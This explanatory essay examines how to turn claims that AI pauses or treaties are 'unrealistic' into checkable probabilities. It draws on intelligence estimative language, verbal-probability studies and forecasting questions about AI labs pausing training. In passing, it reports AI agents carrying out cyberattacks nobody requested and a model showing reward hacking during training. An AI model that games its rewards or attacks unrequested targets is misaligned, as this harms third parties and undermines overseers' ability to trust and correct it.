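# Assigning probabilities to vague policy claims: how to quantify whether a stronger AI safety measure is realistic

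## What it means to call a safety measure unrealistic

Several proposed measures would restrict AI development far more than governments and companies do now. One is a pause, which would halt the training or development of the most capable AI systems for a set time or until developers meet some condition. Others are a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks), a treaty between the leading AI powers, and mandatory outside audits of AI companies. People often object that all of these measures are unrealistic. That objection is a hedged claim, meaning it describes what will or could happen without giving a number. Forecasters can make such a claim precise enough to check. They define the event, look up how often similar things have happened, assign a probability, and score it once the outcome is known.

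Careful people often make hedged claims about AI. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, has called enforceable AI agreements between the United States and China "politically untenable for both countries at present". It argues that the US government has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) to outsiders. In the same text, it calls cooperation on AI "near impossible", coordinated governance ahead of a crisis "unlikely", and binding coordination "difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions". A reader could reasonably take "near impossible" to mean a 1 per cent chance and "unlikely" to mean 20 per cent.

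Supporters of strong measures hedge too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence. They concede that it "is not going to be implemented tomorrow" and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a broader claim that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable", which the blogger thezvi quotes and disputes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

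### Four readings of one sentence

Someone who says "a pause is unrealistic" may mean any of four things, each corresponding to a different question.

| What the speaker means | The question, for a pause | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by some date is improbable | Will the leading AI developers be under a pause by the end of 2028? | A probability of adoption |
| It would probably fail even if people tried | If the United States and China made a serious attempt to agree on a pause, would they reach one? | A probability of adoption, given an attempt |
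| It would not work | If a pause were in force, would it make a disaster less likely? | An estimate of effects |
| It is not worth the effort | Would the people pushing for a pause do more good by pushing for something else? | A comparison of costs and benefits |

Only the top two rows require a probability of adoption, and the two probabilities can differ widely. If there is a 10 per cent chance that governments make a serious attempt at a pause, and a 30 per cent chance that such an attempt would succeed, the chance of a pause by that route is 3 per cent. One person can therefore say "3 per cent" and another "30 per cent, if they try" without disagreeing.

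Much of the public argument over pausing AI development is about the effects of a pause. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied "Pause to do what?" and argued that stopping could raise the risk of an AI takeover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because safety researchers would have learnt little from models that could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by running experiments on bacteria. With the models of 2026, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).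 His estimate of what a slowdown would achieve has risen a lot, but that alone does not show how likely a slowdown is.

Whether the draft treaty is unrealistic depends on which meaning is intended. Scher and colleagues expect that governments won't adopt it soon, but they believe it would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if implemented today, though they add that advances in AI could weaken it. They would therefore agree with a critic who calls the treaty unrealistic because nobody will sign it, but not with one who means that countries would cheat and train AI in secret. The second critic would have to argue against their scheme for tracking AI chips.

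Other objections concern whether a measure is worth having. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that market forces make new laws unnecessary. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that slowing down has significant costs but will be well worth them. None of the three was estimating how likely a measure was to be adopted, but their positions matter to a forecaster because they indicate who would resist. An industry-wide agreement is harder to reach without Meta, whether or not Zuckerberg is right.

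### What the speaker leaves unstated

Even if the speaker makes clear that the claim is about adoption, nobody can assign it a probability yet, because the speaker has not said who would pause, by what date they would do so, how strict the pause would be, or what might happen in the meantime.

In the current debate, how realistic a measure is depends most on who would carry it out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon demand a slowdown, but that no single company can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic took this position in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), it said that a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It did not call for an immediate pause by one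 laboratory, which it thought would merely change who leads. Countries face a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A forecaster should therefore assign separate probabilities to a pause by one company, by the American industry, and by the United States and China together.

Amodei divides his plan by who would act. A single company can give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work. Companies in democratic countries can agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments can try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Huamani reports that OpenAI had done the same by mid-September 2026. Anyone who had called the whole plan unrealistic would already have been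 wrong about this part, at least about whether companies would commit to it.

Proposed measures vary just as widely in strictness. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions of a scheme in which AI developers pause after tests find dangerous capabilities. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a milder request, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). A government could do everything they asked without slowing AI development. At the strict end, the draft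 treaty of Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times that many.

That treaty would itself be a binding limit on AI training, so a binding limit of some kind must be at least as probable as the treaty. Showing that the strictest version has almost no chance therefore doesn't establish how likely the milder ones are.

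A claim that a measure is unrealistic also needs a deadline. If the claim covers only "at present", "tomorrow" or "under current conditions", it is almost impossible to refute, because big policy changes seldom happen that quickly, and it leaves open what happens by 2030. A measure with a constant 3 per cent chance of adoption each year has about a 26 per cent chance of adoption over ten years (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Real chances vary from year to year, but the gap between 3 and 26 per cent is large enough that a speaker who gives no date leaves most of the claim unspecified.

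Speakers are least likely to state their assumptions about intervening events. Chatham House does state them. It expects that durable governance of AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, when the political harm from inaction clearly outweighs the burden of coordination. Its "untenable at present" is therefore compatible with a fair chance of an agreement later, a chance that depends heavily on how likely a crisis is.

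Events can change who supports a safety measure. Amodei had called even a substantial slowing of AI development untenable, but by September 2026 he was asking for one. He says he changed his position because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He may not get the slowdown he asked for, and his request is limited. He does not propose to halt training, and he wants coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". His earlier prediction may still come true, but a forecaster who had assumed he would always oppose a slowdown would have set the odds too low.

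### Probability, conditional probability, base rate and calibration

A probability, as forecasters use the word, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that a defined event will happen. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.03, or 3 per cent, to a pause by the end of 2028 is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag of three red balls and 97 white ones. The evidence behind the belief may be weak. Two people with different information can assign different probabilities without either making a mistake.

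thezvi gives a neat example of the step from words to a number. Amodei had written that "powerful AI", by which he means AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, could be as little as one to two years away. The blogger answered that he would give it less than a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2027, but more than 1 per cent. That is a wide range. Still, a reader who would have said 40 per cent now knows that the two of them disagree, which nobody could have learnt from "could".

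A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. To put invented numbers on the remark about crises, suppose that a binding agreement between the United States and China by 2030 has a 30 per cent chance if a serious AI crisis comes first, and a 1 per cent chance if none does. If the chance of such a crisis is 20 per cent, the overall probability of an agreement is

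0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.068,

or about 7 per cent. Someone who pictures only the world without a crisis will say 1 per cent, and on these numbers will be too low by a factor of nearly seven.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 4 of 200 comparable bills became law, for example, the base rate is 2 per cent. It gives forecasters a starting point before they consider what is special about the current case. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and people often invoke one without counting anything. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert says that a slowdown in AI may be harder to achieve than the Cold War's treaties on nuclear weapons were. Washington and Moscow concluded several of those treaties, so the comparison, though it sounds dismissive, leaves room for a probability well above zero.

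A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10 per cent chance happen. A forecaster who gives each of 200 proposals a 1 per cent chance and then sees ten of them adopted has been too dismissive, since 5 per cent were adopted. A single outcome can rarely show this. If a pause happens, someone who gave it a 3 per cent chance may still be well calibrated, because about three in a hundred such events should happen. Judging calibration requires a record of many forecasts, and calling proposals "unrealistic" does not create one because the word does not state a probability.

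### Three numbers behind one word

People could reasonably call a measure unrealistic if it had a 0.1 per cent, 3 per cent or 15 per cent chance of being adopted. Whether to work for the measure can depend on which of these they mean.

Suppose a campaign for some measure costs $1 million, adoption would be worth $50 million to society, and the measure has no chance without the campaign. (The figures are invented.) If p is the probability of adoption with the campaign, the campaign's expected value is 50p − 1, in millions of dollars.

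| Probability of adoption | Expected benefit | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | $0.05 million | −$0.95 million |
| 3 per cent | $1.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| 15 per cent | $7.5 million | +$6.5 million |

The campaign breaks even when p equals the cost divided by the benefit, which is 1/50, or 2 per cent. At 0.1 per cent it loses money, and at 15 per cent it is an easy choice. At 3 per cent, the result depends on other assumptions. If the measure had a 2 per cent chance anyway, the campaign would add only one percentage point, worth $0.5 million, and would lose money. A failed campaign can also do harm. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei warns that treating no action as too extreme leads to backlash. If failure did a further $1 million of damage, the expected value would fall to about −$0.5 million at 3 per cent but stay above $5 million at 15 per cent.

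Advocates of the strongest measures may answer that the benefit is far larger than $50 million. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and consider even that unacceptable. If the benefit is $50 billion, the break-even probability drops to 0.002 per cent, and a campaign with a 0.1 per cent chance of success is well worth the $1 million it costs.

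The probability still matters at those stakes, because campaigners have to choose between measures. Suppose a milder measure would bring $5 billion in benefits, a tenth as much as the strict one, and has a 15 per cent chance of adoption. Its expected benefit is $750 million. If the strict measure has a 0.1 per cent chance, its expected benefit is only $50 million, and the campaigners should back the milder one. At 3 per cent, the strict measure's expected benefit rises to $1.5 billion, twice that of the milder one.

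## From words to numbers: the 1951 estimate of an attack on Yugoslavia

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts assessed whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow three years earlier. Their report, a National Intelligence Estimate, concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board of National Estimates that had agreed to the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* how readers took that phrase.

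A few days after the report came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had had in mind. Kent answered that his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken "serious possibility" to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what they had meant, and was shocked to find that their figures ranged from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

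About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and a committee of agency representatives had revised and approved it. Apparently none of them had noticed that the board disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant. No attack came in 1951, but a single outcome isn't enough to tell whose figure was right.

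### Kent's table and the people who laughed at it

Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the board, set out to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but gave up because their evidence was too rough to support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels of probability.

| Kent's term | Probability | Margin | Resulting range |
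|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 per cent | ± 6 | 87–99 |
| Probable | 75 per cent | ± 12 | 63–87 |
| Chances about even | 50 per cent | ± 10 | 40–60 |
| Probably not | 30 per cent | ± 10 | 20–40 |
| Almost certainly not | 7 per cent | ± 5 | 2–12 |

The table has no term for a 15 per cent chance or for anything under 2 per cent. Kent accepted "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", though he also told readers to take it as odds of three to one against, or a 25 per cent chance.

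He reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Writers were never to modify it. By that rule "serious possibility" was a mistake, because adding "serious" suggests an estimate of the odds.

Some colleagues liked the chart enough to paste it on their office walls, but many laughed at it. Kent took most seriously the opponents he called "poets", as against "mathematicians" like himself. The poets thought that a writer on uncertain human affairs can convey only a general sense of things, and they wanted to keep phrases like "distinctly possible", which suggest odds that the writer could not defend if asked. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, so a carefully chosen word would be wasted on them. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. After Foster left, Kent dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary and kept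 up what he called a guerrilla campaign.

He also suspected a less respectable motive, which was to avoid responsibility. He thought people hate making an estimate that is difficult but not impossible, so they choose an expression that sounds definite but doesn't commit them to one. A critic who calls a pause "unrealistic" may be doing the same.

### Wark's survey and the present American standard

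For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark surveyed how readers understand such words. He sent a list of 41 expressions to several intelligence offices and a shorter version to policy staffs at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and got answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. For each expression, they chose a probability between 0 and 100 per cent, in steps of ten, or marked that no number fit. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 per cent of the answers lay within ten points of the most common answer.

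Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. Answers for "unlikely" centred on 20 per cent, and 80 per cent of the analysts put it between 10 and 30. Answers for "some slight chance" centred on 10 per cent. "Serious possibility" failed because only 49 per cent of the analysts came within ten points of the most common answer, and most answers ranged from 25 to 95. The analysts had not adopted Kent's special use of "possible", since their most common reading of "possibly" was 50 per cent.

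Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression. Wark guessed that people who disliked the exercise had mostly thrown the form away, so the result probably overstates how willing officials were to use numbers. His definition of consensus is also generous, because it includes readings of "unlikely" as both 10 and 30 per cent, which differ by a factor of three.

American intelligence agencies eventually got an official scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, is an order from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. As amended in 2022, it requires analysts who express likelihood in words to use a set scale:

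| Directive 203's term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5 per cent |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20 per cent |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45 per cent |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55 per cent |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80 per cent |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95 per cent |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99 per cent |

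The directive also bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a "confidence level" in the same sentence. Confidence here describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, so an analyst can judge a pause very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement.

The official scale fills the gaps in the middle of Kent's scale but does not match how Wark's respondents used the words. They centred "unlikely" on 20 per cent, the bottom of the directive's band for the word. An official who understood the word as they did would take "unlikely" to mean about 20 per cent even when the analyst meant 40. The scale also has no term for anything below 1 per cent, so an analyst using it cannot distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance.

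One practitioner, writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome, and argues that analysts rarely use it because a plain "likely" works better. The writer adds that much of the best intelligence work happens in quick emails or phone calls, where nobody consults a seven-point scale.

### How people read the words

Psychologists have since repeated Wark's exercise many times, usually with students. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, with between 11 and 683 participants each, and averaged the percentages given for 35 phrases, each covered by at least four studies. The averages rise in a sensible order and in fairly even steps, from 7 per cent for "impossible" to 95 per cent for "definite". But for 29 of the phrases, the studies disagreed by more than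 chance would explain. In one experiment the paper cites, participants put "likely" anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent.

The 7 per cent average for "impossible" is a reason to distrust such averages for small probabilities. Nobody can answer below zero, so careless or generous answers raise the average, with no errors in the other direction to offset them. Averages will therefore tend to make phrases near the bottom of the scale look more probable than most people mean by them.

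People often misread probability terms even when they have a published scale. David Budescu and colleagues studied how people read the terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, which attaches a numerical range to each term. According to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)'s *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's readings agreed poorly with the panel's table, and giving them the table improved agreement only slightly. Some readers reversed the order of the terms. People also took low probabilities to be higher than the panel meant and high ones to be lower.

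Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the American scale on 924 people in an online experiment. They compared four formats, one of which printed the numbers in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". People kept to the official ranges less well for negatively worded terms, which critics of a policy mostly use, than for positive ones.

How people read a probability word also depends on the event it describes. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, part of the effect of context comes from how common people already believe the event to be. Someone who thinks that industries often halt dangerous work may hear "a pause is unlikely" as 25 per cent, while someone who has never heard of such a halt may hear 5 per cent. Each listener's estimate of the speaker's view would then partly reflect their own. *Imprecision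 and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that includes 24 studies of how people turn such words into numbers, reports mild and severe outcomes separately, on the expectation that people would read the same word differently for each. It still found wide variation, both between studies and within them.

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can express the same probability and still have opposite effects on a listener. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality, which Teigen (2022) explains in *Combining verbal forecasts*. A speaker who believes the probability of a pause is 10 per cent can honestly say either "there is a small chance of a pause" or "a pause is unlikely". The first phrase draws the listener's attention to reasons why a pause might happen, and the second to reasons why it won't.

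In a talk, Teigen (2025) demonstrates that people can use "possible" and "almost impossible" to describe an outcome with the same odds. He described a lottery with ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000, and asked people to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win …". Most of them (80 per cent) wrote $1,000. He then gave them "In this lottery, it is almost impossible to win …", and they wrote $1,000 again.

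Kent noted the same difficulty in a footnote. A 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will sound far more negative than intended. The numbers people give for opposite phrases are also asymmetric. In the survey of 188 people reported in *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), "quite likely" came out at 79 per cent and "quite unlikely" at 11 per cent, not the 21 per cent that symmetry would give.

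Calling an outcome "unrealistic" strongly suggests that it won't happen, and in ordinary use also implies that it isn't worth pursuing. An advocate who says "there is a 5 per cent chance of a treaty" and an opponent who says "a treaty is unrealistic" may agree on how likely the treaty is and disagree only about whether a 5 per cent chance is worth pursuing.

### How language models read them

A reader might ask a chatbot what a critic meant by "unrealistic". Researchers have tested how well language models interpret more common phrases of this kind.

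In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences in which a named speaker believes that something is, say, "unlikely", and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Nobody could check the statements, such as that the speaker's boss has two pets. Seven of the ten models came closer to the most common human answers than the average person did.

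The models did worse when the statements were checkable facts. For the same word, the six best models gave answers that averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. The models' estimates of what the speaker believed were influenced by whether the statement was true. If a model with the same fault were asked what a critic means by calling a treaty unrealistic, its answer would depend partly on how likely its training makes a treaty seem.

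In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from small open ones up to GPT-5.5, to assign a number to each of eleven phrases, with no speaker or statement attached. They asked ten times for each phrase and compared the answers with averages from older human studies. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people, but they tended to assign higher numbers, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The widest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent and people at 37. There was weak evidence that the excess was larger for negative words like "unlikely" than for positive ones.

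They also gave a model a number, asked for a phrase to match, and in a separate query asked what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four of the smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

While those experiments concern how models read the words, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models use them in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They had models attach hedges to their answers, then fitted to each hedge the number that best predicted whether the answer was right. On science questions, the fitted value for GPT-4o's "very likely" was 36 per cent, whereas people take the phrase to mean about 85 per cent. The fitted value for "likely" was zero, which suggests that the individual values are unreliable. Still, a reader who takes a model's "very likely" to mean what people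 usually mean by it may be trusting it too much.

### A number for "unrealistic"

None of the large word lists includes "unrealistic". It is missing from Wark's 41 expressions, from the 35 that Vogel and colleagues averaged, and from a table of about 115 phrases that Duan and colleagues compiled from earlier studies of people. There seems to be no published measurement of the word, so a table can at best bracket it between words that researchers have measured.

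| Phrase | Directive 203 | Wark's respondents | Average in Duan and colleagues' table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–45 per cent | 10–30 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 per cent | – | 12 per cent |
| Almost impossible | – | – | 8 per cent |
| Remote | 1–5 per cent | – | 7 per cent |
| Highly improbable | 5–20 per cent | – | 5 per cent |
| Almost no chance | 1–5 per cent | – | – |

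A fair translation of "unrealistic" is 1 to 20 per cent, with some allowance for speakers who mean less than 1. Someone who chooses it over "unlikely" probably means something stronger, so the upper end should be near 20 per cent. They also haven't said "impossible", which suggests a lower end near that of "almost no chance", at 1 per cent. This range is a judgement based on neighbouring words, and a survey of what people mean by "unrealistic" could overturn it.

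The lower end is less certain than the upper, because "highly improbable" averages lower than "remote" in the table, whereas the directive ranks "remote" lower. Different teams also get different numbers from much the same data. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses the averages of Vogel and colleagues and puts "almost impossible" in the band from 10 to 20 per cent. Duan and colleagues used those averages along with other sources and got 8 per cent.

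The middle of the range can misrepresent what the speaker believes. Suppose a listener thinks the speaker equally likely to mean 0.1, 3 or 15 per cent. The average is about 6 per cent, which is not one of the figures the listener thinks the speaker might mean. An average for Kent's board would likewise have hidden that its members, whose figures ran from 20 to 80 per cent, had no common view. The range from 1 to 20 per cent also includes the 2 per cent at which the $1 million campaign in the earlier example breaks even, so a campaigner cannot tell from the translation whether the campaign would be a waste of money if the critic's belief is correct.

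### Asking the speaker

The chairman of the Policy Planning Staff learnt what Kent meant by asking him. A table could not have told him, because it describes how a population uses a word, and he needed to know how Kent had used it. Several reviews have found that individuals use these words fairly consistently, even though they differ widely from one another, but other studies dispute this consistency. If individuals are consistent, asking a speaker once what they mean by "unrealistic" also helps to interpret the word the next time they use it.

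The first thing to ask is what the speaker thinks will not happen, and by when, since "unrealistic" may not be a claim about adoption at all. After that, a few plain questions usually produce a number:

- Out of 100 situations that looked like this one, in how many would the measure be adopted by that date?
- What is the lowest figure you would find reasonable, and the highest?
- How sure are you that it will *not* be adopted?
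- Would you be more surprised by adoption or by rolling two sixes with a pair of dice? (Two sixes come up about 3 per cent of the time.)

The third question is a check on the first. A speaker who gives adoption 10 per cent and is "99 per cent sure" that it won't happen has given inconsistent answers and may want to reconsider them. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities for all the possible outcomes often don't add up to one, and that people tend to be overconfident. Asking for a number reveals what the speaker believes, but the belief may still be wrong.

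Some people refuse to give a probability, or give one carelessly to end the conversation. Asking them to choose between two bets avoids both problems. They can pick one of two free tickets, each of which pays $100 on 1 January 2029 if it wins. The first wins if the leading AI developers are under a pause by the end of 2028. The second wins if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 10 of them red.

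A speaker who prefers the bag thinks a pause has less than a 10 per cent chance. The next bag has only one red ball in 100. If the speaker now prefers the pause ticket, their probability is between 1 and 10 per cent, and a bag with four red balls narrows the range further. When the speaker has no preference between the tickets, the share of red balls equals their probability. If the speaker still prefers the bag with one red ball in 100, a bag of 1,000 balls can be used to test lower probabilities.

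The method works because the tickets are free and pay the same amount on the same day. They differ only in the chance of winning, so disliking gambling or having no use for $100 gives a speaker no reason to prefer one over the other. The method can still go wrong if the speaker expects a pause only after a catastrophe in which $100 would be worth little, because the pause ticket will then look worse than its probability warrants. Few people have a feel for the difference between one red ball in 1,000 and one in 5,000, so very low answers deserve less trust than answers around 5 or 10 per cent.

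### The case for words

Many scholars and officials still agree with the analysts Kent called poets. They hold that putting a number on a political judgement is false precision, because no one could tell from the evidence whether the chance is 6 per cent or 8. Vague wording also lets people who disagree sign the same estimate. Everyone on the board could sign "serious possibility" for Yugoslavia, but they might never have published if they had needed to agree on one figure.

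That second advantage comes with a risk that readers will misunderstand. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an early version of a study of forecasts discussed below, gives an example from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, had meant something closer to "not too good". Sixteen years later, as Friedman and colleagues note, he was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. A group that disagrees can also publish its range of estimates. The State Department would have learned more in 1951 from "Our estimates run from 20 to 80 per cent" than from the phrase that everyone accepted.

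Researchers can test the objection about false precision. If the difference between 6 and 8 per cent is noise, rounding both to the same figure should not make forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts to match common verbal categories, including those that American analysts are supposed to use, and scored both versions against what had happened. This is like replacing every forecast in the "very unlikely" band, from 5 to 20 per cent, with 12.5 per cent. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the detail lost in rounding had contained real information.

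The loss was uneven. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) that the broad categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. This matters for "unrealistic" proposals because a single phrase covers the widest range of odds, relative to their size, when the odds are low. The directive puts 1 and 5 per cent in the same band, though one is five times the other.

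The result also counts against Kent's decision to use five steps, which he made because he thought eleven were too many for the evidence. But the people in the tournament had chosen to forecast and had answered precisely worded questions. A commentator who has never put a number on anything may have no finer estimate to round, and can honestly answer "somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent". In another respect, the study understates the problem with words, because it measured only the detail lost by rounding. Its rounded forecasts were still numbers that nobody could misread. When Kent's board wrote "serious possibility", the State Department lost the detail and also misjudged the odds.

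Friedman and colleagues recommend keeping the words and adding numbers to them. A critic can still call a pause "unrealistic", keeping the word's discouraging tone, and add "by which I mean about 3 per cent by the end of 2028".

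## From a claim to a question: would a leading AI company pause training?

A critic who says "3 per cent by the end of 2028" still hasn't said what would count as a pause. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, had to define one for its question *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). The question, which opened on 1 March 2024, asked whether at least one of the three companies would announce, before 2026, that it was "pausing all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons. A training run is the long computation by which a model learns, and developers usually measure its size by the computing power it uses.

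Metaculus combines its users' answers into a community forecast, which fell as the deadline came closer.

| When | Forecasters | Community forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 82 | 5 per cent |
| January 2025 | 83 | 3 per cent |
| June 2025 | 85 | 2.5 per cent |
| Autumn 2025 | 129 | 0.1 per cent |

In January 2025 Metaculus's forecast was 3 per cent, with a range of 1 to 10 per cent, so forecasters could agree that a pause was unlikely and still give probabilities that differed by a factor of ten.

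The question appears to resolve to No. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that August 2026 was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading companies to reveal such a training pause. There is no sign that any of the three companies announced one before 2026.

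### The six parts of the question

Whoever writes a question like this has to fix six things, and changing any of them changes the probability.

| Part | 2024 wording | A changed wording | The probability should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | At least one of the three companies | All three | Fall |
| Act | Announce a pause | Carry out a pause | Probably rise |
| Threshold | All training runs above a certain size | Some training runs | Rise |
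| Stated reason | Safety | Any reason | Rise |
| Deadline | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Rise |
| Judge | Metaculus | A newspaper | Rise or fall |

Defining the actor, threshold, reason or deadline more strictly can't raise the probability, because a strict event can't be more probable than a looser one that includes it. How much the probability falls, if at all, can't be worked out from logic alone.

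The probability depends on whether the question is about at least one company pausing or all three. Suppose each company has a 1 per cent chance of announcing a pause. If the three decide independently, the chance that at least one announces a pause is 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3 per cent, and the chance that all three do is one in a million. If they always move together, both chances are 1 per cent. AI companies watch the same incidents and worry about the same rivals, so the actual chances lie between these two cases.

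The change from "all" to "some" probably matters most. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, offers a contract with much looser terms. The contract, *AIPAUSE*, pays out if OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI has paused development or training "on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. A version with a deadline of 1 January 2027 stood at 13 per cent in early June 2026, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. The Metaculus question stood at 2.5 per cent at about the same distance from its own deadline. The comparison is rough, because the Kalshi price came a year later, reflects different people's bets and covers a fourth company. Still, a fivefold gap is about what one would expect from wording this much looser.

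The wording may even be too loose. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* quotes a trader who found the question weird because companies "routinely pause development" and delay models over safety concerns. If that is right and a routine delay counts, the probability should have been close to 100 per cent. A price of 13 per cent makes sense only if traders expected the judge to require something more dramatic. Under the short version of the rules, The New York Times verifies the outcome, so traders were partly betting on whether the newspaper would call some event a pause.

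The effect of replacing "announce" with "carry out" is harder to assess, because a company can announce a pause and not go through with it, or halt its training and tell nobody. The second seems more common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes two steps the company took months earlier. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn its rewards without doing the task. In April it froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for about a month. Neither step paused all large runs, but both show that a company can act long before it publishes an account. A question about whether a company carries out a pause therefore needs a judge who can find out about unannounced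 pauses. Otherwise, it will resolve as No even if one happens.

A question can also require a narrower reason than "safety". In the Metaculus question *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether companies would do so before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. Its threshold ("any of their models") is looser than that of the 2024 question, but its required reason is stricter, so logic alone doesn't determine which should have had the higher probability. The 2023 question resolved No for all three companies.

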